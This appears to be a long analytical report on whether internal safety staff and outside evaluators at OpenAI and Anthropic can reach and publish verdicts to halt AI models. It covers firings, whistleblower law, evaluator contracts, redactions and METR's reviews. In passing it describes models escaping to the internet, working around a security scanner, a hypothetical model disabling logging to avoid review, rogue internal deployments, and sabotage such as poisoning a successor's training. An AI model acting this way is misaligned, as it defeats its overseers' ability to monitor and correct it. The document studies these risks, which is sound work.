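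By 18 November, OpenAI said it reviewed a model before moving it to each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. During research, the model trains without live internet access while teams of other models try to break out of the same kind of closed environment. Before giving more staff access, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it if it does not. Staff then use it with access to the internet and company systems. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and reviews alerts from internal use, and outsiders test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

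At Larch's maker, a review would come before the engineers' weeks of in-house use, and alerts from those weeks would inform the decision about public release. OpenAI's system is now also supposed to pause work automatically if a research model reaches the internet. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to, and the output also stops if that control system fails.

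In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI also held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These delays came closer to stopping a release than either training pause did, but the company imposed them on itself, under standards that it wrote and can change.

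### The three dismissals

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the attack independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company. METR published a detailed report in late August.

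All three also worked on ways for OpenAI to find reasons to stop. Korbak had been investigating why "chain-of-thought monitorability" (how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning) had declined in Astra-class models. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving monitorability. Wang, who had earlier led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

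The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni on 1 October. OpenAI said then that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. A week later they published a letter to three oversight bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story to *The Information* about less monitorable model designs, and pointed out that the story had undermined their work. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

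Their accounts of the individual cases differ. Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In the letter, the three wrote that he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies during an investigation whose rules the company was still making up. They wrote that Balesni had shared material with people at other organisations after removing sensitive details and checking with his managers. He also understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

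Neither side's account connects Wang's case to METR. She had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denied that the firings were retaliation. On 9 October it said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it called the matter a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), but did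 not connect it to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI has not disclosed which policies each person broke, what information they shared or who received it, so outsiders can't check, for example, whether colleagues who handled information in the same way kept their jobs. The three also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They said that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

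The case is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes adverse findings. METR's report had been out for about a month, and none of the three says the company fired them for a particular verdict about a model. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests, but the public evidence is not enough to establish whether he is right. People who work with outside investigators handle a lot of confidential material, and a company can legitimately dismiss someone who is careless with it.

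The dismissals could still make adverse findings riskier for everyone who stayed. A researcher who needs to explain an embarrassing incident to METR now knows that a colleague was fired, reportedly over how he did that same job. Because the researcher doesn't know what the colleague did wrong, the safest response is to share less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account of the firings is true. They also feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened, since METR was among the organisations that began embedded assessments at OpenAI in November.

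### What protection does the law give?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

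Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

If a biologist at Larch's maker told the attorney general that the model was about to help people make a virus, she would have a strong claim to protection. SB 53 would not protect her for telling METR instead, because its list of recipients includes neither outside evaluators nor journalists. This gap matters for work like Korbak's, in which an employee's main contact is with an evaluator. The "specific and substantial danger" test also fits some warnings badly. A gradual decline in how well people can monitor models makes many disasters a little more likely, but an employee may struggle to point to a specific one.

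The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. The United States has no equivalent national safety regime for frontier AI. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had supported SB 53 and wanted Congress to pass mandatory national requirements. Even a perfect whistleblower law would protect only the person who reports a risk, so the company could keep the biologist in her job and still release Larch despite her warning.

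### Do reporting lines rule out "halt"?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release but cannot order a halt, however good its evidence. Critics of internal evaluation argue that a safety team cannot say "halt" when it reports to the people who want to ship, but taken literally, this is wrong about OpenAI. Suppose the group had a recording of an untrained volunteer making a virus with Larch's help. Nothing in the *Preparedness Framework* would stop the group from recommending against release, and it is hard to imagine the leadership rejecting that recommendation.

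The argument is much stronger when the evidence is middling. In a hypothetical case, Larch's filter blocks most dangerous questions, two specialists think this is not enough, and a rival is about to launch a similar model. The specialists' manager answers to executives who can decide that the filter "sufficiently" reduces the risk. The specialists may also expect this decision and, like an outside evaluator under pressure, write a milder report. We can't learn much about such a case from OpenAI's two training pauses, because in both a model had broken out onto the internet, and one escape had victims outside the company.

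Safety staff have a large advantage over any outsider because they can see the work as it happens. OpenAI's monitors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and can also check its actions and reasoning across a whole task. In an earlier case, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after it worked around a security scanner and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. An evaluator who received the finished model shortly before launch would probably have missed this, since each step could look acceptable on its own.

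Moving all safety evaluation outside the company would therefore lose evidence that can justify a halt, but if it stays inside, the people with the best evidence depend on their employer to act on it. The board's committee is the one body at OpenAI that could decide in the staff's favour, but only if it hears their doubts before the executives have decided. A single published case showing what happened when the Safety Advisory Group advised against a release that the leadership wanted would be better evidence of the staff's power than both of the 2026 pauses.

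## What do contracts let outside evaluators examine and publish?

Outside evaluators can now publish unfavourable conclusions about OpenAI's models, but OpenAI chooses what they examine and can ask them to cut confidential evidence from their reports. It has barred at least one of them from publishing results about models that only its own staff use. It has not asked any of the four organisations that signed up in November 2026 whether it should release or stop a model.

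### Contracts before 2026

METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found when it tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. By 2025, evaluators could publish with permission. That November, OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test its models before launch, without saying which organisation had signed each contract.

Under one contract excerpt, evaluators may publish their work for research or education if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI said it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the clause doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusal, so it wouldn't prevent OpenAI from rejecting a report because it disliked the verdict. There is no sign that OpenAI has done so. METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's on the earlier model o1, and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular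 were all published after OpenAI reviewed them. However, published reports are weak evidence of how a company uses a veto, because they exclude any it blocked.

The contract's definition of confidential information creates a bigger problem for a verdict of "halt". It covers everything an evaluator creates or discovers by using a "non-public model", meaning one that OpenAI has not released by the date the evaluator wants to publish. Suppose an evaluator on these terms tests Larch and concludes that its maker should not release it. Unless the company gives special permission, the evaluator can't publish that conclusion while the release decision is still open. If the company takes the advice, Larch stays non-public and the evaluator's work stays confidential. If the company launches Larch anyway, the evaluator can ask for approval to publish, but only after the launch.

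The definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of a model. Evaluators often test an early version. If the developer changes it before launch, the results may stay confidential even after the finished model is released. In another excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but those covering trade secrets continue.

The contract's terms were also confidential, so an evaluator who couldn't publish a finding couldn't show anyone the clause that prevented it. If an evaluator reported nothing, readers couldn't tell whether it had found nothing or wasn't allowed to publish what it found. The excerpts let evaluators disclose what a law or a court requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure, but contain no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator.

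OpenAI responded publicly to some outsiders' recommendations, though these concerned its methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked some to review its method and results instead. It then published which of their suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The reviewers' job was to improve the experiment, not to say whether OpenAI should release the model. Experts who tried biological scenarios on GPT-5 had an even smaller role. They scored how much the model helped them, and OpenAI used the scores in its own assessment.

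### Four assessors and their questions

In 2025, outside evaluators by default saw only models that OpenAI intended to release or considered ready for use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face exposed the weakness of this arrangement, since tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage inside the company, for example by poisoning its successor's training. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an evaluator can't learn about those procedures by testing the model alone.

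The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November focus on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or in use by staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects OpenAI's and the assessors' descriptions of the work, and Transluce published its own terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | That each of four safety claims is true, false or undecided |
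| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | That the run produced such behaviour, including kinds that OpenAI's own tests missed |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | That those evaluations catch or miss behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | That something in the training needs fixing |

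OpenAI could get favorable reports from all four evaluators and still not know whether a model was safe enough to sell. If the model were Larch, none of them would have tested whether it helps people make a virus, because their remits cover what models do against their developers' wishes, not criminal misuse.

It is less clear whether the assessors could reach a verdict of "halt". Their questions don't include it, but the terms they have described don't forbid it. Transluce has editorial control over its report, so it could presumably add that OpenAI should stop using a model until its deception tests improve. OpenAI would have no obligation to respond.

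METR has the most freedom within its remit. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that METR would set its own priorities and adjust its searches and experiments as it went. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in training, and read records of the model's attempts at tasks and of what the monitors flagged. But this access covers only one training run. Finding that the run had taught a model to cheat would be a serious adverse finding about OpenAI's training, but if METR found nothing, other runs could still have the problem. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.

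Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the purpose isn't to reach a public verdict. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, but he is still glad of it because it gives OpenAI extra help understanding its models.

### What narrow access does to a verdict

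Apollo's assignment is the closest to a conventional audit because it has definite claims to check: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Six people from Apollo are to work on these claims for four months and publish two reports.

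Each of the first three claims is that something doesn't happen, so a single counterexample would refute it, but confirming it requires looking almost everywhere. Suppose Larch's training had twenty stages and its maker let an assessor see only one. If that stage rewarded the model for deceiving its supervisors, the first claim is false regardless of the other nineteen. If it didn't, the assessor has learned little about the rest. Narrow access therefore rules out a favourable verdict and makes an adverse one less likely, though still possible.

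In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

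OpenAI's announcement partly supports Apollo. For the first stage it promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and behaviour that monitors had flagged. "Selected" gives OpenAI wide discretion over what to share, but "models" is plural, so access to part of one model's training would fall short of the announcement. Chen's word "initial" suggests that more access might follow, and the two sides were still negotiating. If the access stayed as Meinke described it, Apollo could not properly judge the claim about internal use, because training records don't show what a model did later for OpenAI's engineers.

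If limited access kept Apollo Research from reaching a conclusion, it could at least say so. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement, and each of its reports will list the questions it could not assess. The 2025 contracts kept their own terms secret, so an evaluator working under them would have found it much harder to publish a verdict of "unable to conclude" and attribute it to limited access. Even a protected right can be risky to use, because Apollo still needs OpenAI to agree to wider access. Chen said OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" during the discussions.

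### Time, access and staff

Transluce has six weeks for the pilot, starting in early December and including the Christmas holidays. That could be enough time to expose a badly designed evaluation, but it is a short time to establish that a whole set of evaluations misses nothing important. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and says that it and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

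Transluce gets better access than outside evaluators usually do. It will see a few models and can read their raw chains of thought (their written reasoning). It can also run some of its own tests, read the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases and study many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. But OpenAI selects which of its internal evaluations Transluce reviews. If OpenAI chose the best ones, Transluce could accurately report that they were good, and readers might wrongly assume the others were too.

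Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A refusal could leave Transluce with an inconclusive verdict instead of a firm one. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI more reason to grant requests, since readers might wonder what it was hiding if it refused. The disclosures also help readers interpret a mild report.

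OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Companies have good reason to screen outsiders before giving them access to unreleased models. The clause doesn't block a verdict, but it could weaken one if OpenAI treated past public criticism as a conflict of interest. There is no evidence that it has. OpenAI's protocol for the assessments also covers disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

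Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI's general policy is to offer its assessors compensation that never depends on their results, and neither arrangement rules out any verdict.

The restrictions on talking to employees could do more damage. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that employees help an evaluator find its blind spots.

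An assessor who can't talk freely to staff will mostly find problems that somebody wrote down. An engineer who suspects that a monitor isn't working may have no document to prove it, and she is unlikely to contact Apollo if her employer will hear about it, especially after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had been dealing with METR. The clause therefore makes adverse findings that start with a tip less likely. In response, OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

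### Can OpenAI veto a finding?

Under the 2025 contract excerpts, evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, so OpenAI could block publication. The 2026 agreements that Transluce and Apollo describe give it less control. OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to Apollo's announcement. OpenAI therefore has no general veto over either evaluator's conclusions, but it has a lot of control over how much of their evidence the public sees.

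Apollo's rule bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction for one particular reason, but OpenAI could usually give another, because nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is confidential. Suppose Apollo wanted to write that OpenAI's monitors had missed 30 of 100 planted sabotage attempts in a particular training run. OpenAI could object that the figure and the details of the run would help a competitor or an attacker. Apollo could still report that the monitors missed a worrying share of the attempts, and explain that a redaction prevented it from giving the number. Readers could not check that verdict, and OpenAI could dispute it without addressing the figure.

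Redaction therefore weakens both adverse and favourable findings without blocking them, but a company has less reason to cut evidence that makes it look good. Assessors have one real protection, since both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions.

The rule for employees' statements is stricter. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it or find the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

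Requiring attestation is reasonable because the engineer may have misremembered, or may know about only one of several monitors. A formal statement from the company is better evidence than a remark over lunch, and it commits OpenAI to an account that later evidence could contradict. But OpenAI controls both ways of confirming the engineer's remark, since it decides whether to attest and which records Apollo can see. If it declined to attest and kept the October records outside the scope, Apollo could not publish what the engineer said, even if it was true.

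OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before a report comes out. Constantin reported in September that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a period, and the protocol for the embedded assessments includes responsible disclosure periods. Security researchers routinely accept these delays because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A delay makes less sense if the finding is that OpenAI should stop using a model, because publishing that finding gives attackers little help and the decision may be weeks old by the time the delay ends.

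### Misbehaviour in an unreleased model

OpenAI comes closest to an outright veto over one category of results. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce cannot publish any findings about internal-only models, good or bad.

Suppose Larch's maker has signed an agreement like Transluce's, and Larch is still an internal-only model that the company's engineers use to write code. In the second week, the assessors read its chains of thought and find that in 12 of 400 tasks it switched off a logging tool because it expected a reviewer to object to what it was about to do.

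Assessors can tell the company everything immediately. None of the terms Transluce has described restrict what they say to their company contact, or to the executives if the contact isn't interested. The company could suspend the use of Larch the same afternoon.

The board's safety committee, which can stop a release at OpenAI, will also get the complete, unredacted findings. This is the agreement's best feature, because an assessor's "halt" can reach a body able to enforce it. But it may not get there in time. Disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go first to the contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, but mentions no duty or deadline for the committee to respond. If the committee learned about the logging tool only from the final report, engineers might have kept using Larch for another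 month.

The public would learn nothing about the 12 tasks. The published report would cover only released models, so its findings would be the same however Larch had behaved. The assessors might be able to add that the company's restrictions had affected their conclusions, which would make an attentive reader suspicious but wouldn't reveal what Larch had done. If the company later released Larch, the assessors might be able to publish the result. The 2025 contracts would have allowed this with OpenAI's approval, but Transluce's description of its terms doesn't make clear whether they would.

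In practice, the restriction favours the company. It also prevents an assessor from publishing a finding that Larch is entirely trustworthy, but the company could announce that result itself and has little reason to announce a bad one.

Apollo has announced no such restriction, and one of its two reports will cover internal deployment. If Apollo found the same 12 tasks in monitoring records, it could publish the conclusion that an internal model had evaded oversight, although OpenAI might ask it to remove the evidence. Whether the public hears about a dangerous unreleased model could therefore depend on which assessor finds the problem.

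OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep unreleased models secret, since competitors could learn from a detailed report what it is about to sell. But it could protect that information without a complete bar. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. The companies still had a great deal of control, since they could refuse to approve an embarrassing detail. But unlike Transluce, METR could publish a judgement that drew on its tests of unreleased models.

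### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, weeks after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Mowshowitz describes this as a response to Anthropic, which had already pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access. By the end of the month, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such pledges could fail if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

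The agreements OpenAI signed in November don't keep Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An ordinary employee can have a serious conversation with a colleague without the company's permission, and can read at least some of what colleagues write to one another on Slack. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that even before the December dispute, Apollo had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord on AI and did not mention Altman's promise. He suspects the company is backing away from that stronger promise, though he hopes he is wrong.

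Full employee access would not be enough, however. OpenAI's employees see far more than Transluce will, but they can't publish a report on it, and the safety researchers among them can only recommend a halt. An outsider with the same access and duty of confidentiality couldn't tell the public anything. Public verdicts therefore depend as much on the right to publish as on access. The November agreements improve on the publication terms of the 2025 contracts.

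There is a case for the pilots even if they fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz argues that people should welcome credible evaluators doing valuable work inside a company, and also point out that the company promised more. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Outside evaluators have also produced uncomfortable findings under imperfect terms. NPR cites a recent report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's development of new models, which alarmed many people in the field.

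Critics reply that first versions tend to become the standard, and that OpenAI already uses these assessments in a political argument. Faisal writes that the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. The pilots' limits are tolerable if the aim is to experiment with giving outsiders better access, particularly since the assessors can describe those limits in public, but they are much harder to accept in a substitute for a regulator. A regulator could ask whether a model should be on the market at all, and would not need the developer's permission to look at the rest of the training.

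## What happened when METR reviewed companies' safety claims?

METR has said publicly that one of Anthropic's safety arguments was inadequate and that another understated how fast the company's research was speeding up. Both times, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low. METR's main verdicts cover how large a risk is and how well the company has argued its case, not whether the company should sell the model.

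### Right conclusion, weak argument

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report about sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk from two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low but not negligible. It considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or leaving back doors in code. Its case also rested on the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

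METR graded Anthropic's reasoning and its information separately in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). No claim got the worst grade, "critical", which was for a flaw severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic's claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Anthropic's tests could miss a problem if a model learned during training to leave a bad motive out of its written reasoning, or to recognise a test without thinking about it in words. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

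METR had read the unredacted report and a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including some about whether training had pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. It looked again only after METR asked for details, then found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake.

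METR wanted to check the other answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately, which was more freedom than OpenAI later gave Apollo Research. But by the time METR finished, it had interviewed only one person.

Anthropic cut little from the public version, mainly technical details of how it trains its models, and METR considered the cuts justified. Readers lost more information through Anthropic's revisions than through these cuts. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the faults, as a reviewer would hope, but readers of the final documents couldn't see how weak the original argument had been.

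In 2026 METR began publishing a review of each version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic completed on 11 February, and a second review covers the 3 March revision. METR recommends the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

METR again saw the unredacted report. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main worry was evaluation awareness, which had also contributed to Apollo's decision not to formally assess this model. METR also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more.

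METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This is sensible evidence, but a company can supply it only after releasing a model. A reviewer who reasoned the same way about Larch before its launch would have to be less sure. METR's review came out on 12 March, about five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so it couldn't have informed the decision to release it.

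The May 2026 review, in which METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, was much harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the survey covered 16 people. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had given the same answer, as many as 17% of its staff could plausibly have disagreed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

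A bigger survey would not have fixed every problem with Anthropic's argument, which focused on whether AI could fully automate research. AI could greatly speed up research before it did all the work, and METR thought this could be dangerous too.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed only because its own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do R&D in key fields, and because nobody had since publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

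Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, which METR also reviewed. The two already agreed about the level of risk. METR kept its criticisms of the survey and of the gap about acceleration, and it still directs readers to its original review, where it called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's argument depended heavily on internal test suites and monitoring that the public couldn't see. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any particular redactions, and METR did not judge whether the company was right to leave that material out.

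### Could AI agents run loose inside a company?

Each of those reviews started from an argument Anthropic had made. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR instead asked whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March could have started a "rogue deployment". This means a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

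METR considered what harmful actions the companies' agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive) and whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed (opportunity). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three needed to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

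This was an uncomfortable verdict on four of the largest AI developers, but none of them had the right to block the public report. They could withhold their own confidential details. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made small edits to improve accuracy or add information.

A company could still leave the pilot unannounced until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined, disliked where the work was heading and withdrawn. METR also acknowledged that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers can therefore learn that internal agents were a problem in early 2026, but they can't easily work out which of the four companies had the most reason to stop using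 them.

METR has published more specific criticism after examining a single company's defences. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where one of its employees had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

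### How much faster was Anthropic improving its models?

In May, METR criticised Anthropic for missing the possibility that AI could accelerate research without fully automating it. By the autumn, that possibility was METR's main subject. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated that the pace had less than doubled. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress can apply once the pace doubles.

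METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

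The public statement was true if that estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than two. METR objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The objection seems fair, because the difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and anyone watching the threshold would have wanted to know that Anthropic thought it might already have passed two.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the relevant researchers at METR, like those at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The two organisations disagreed more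 about what Anthropic should have told the public than about what had happened.

On the same day, METR published a larger study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, starting on 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results.

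For its main public measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation for the gap is that the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

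A reader with only these numbers couldn't tell whether the pace of progress had doubled or barely changed. Most of the METR team, who had seen much more, judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and were more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

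In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much bigger change, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the two figures may be compatible. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the study, had not seen the unredacted version and was writing in a personal capacity.

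In the earlier example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, and a doubled pace multiplies effective scale by 81. If computing power only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow by a factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms must improve at three times their old rate. That improvement depends on both researchers' labour and the computing power they need to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model the two inputs matter equally, so tripling the rate through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimated that it would take roughly four to nine times as much, and perhaps ten once the easiest ideas have run out. This makes METR's estimate somewhat more believable, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

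### What Anthropic removed

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

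Anthropic had cut far less from METR's earlier work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but had done neither. The review was fairly lightweight, though, and based only on the August report.

| METR publication | What the company could do | What it did |
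|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review the text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Made no changes |
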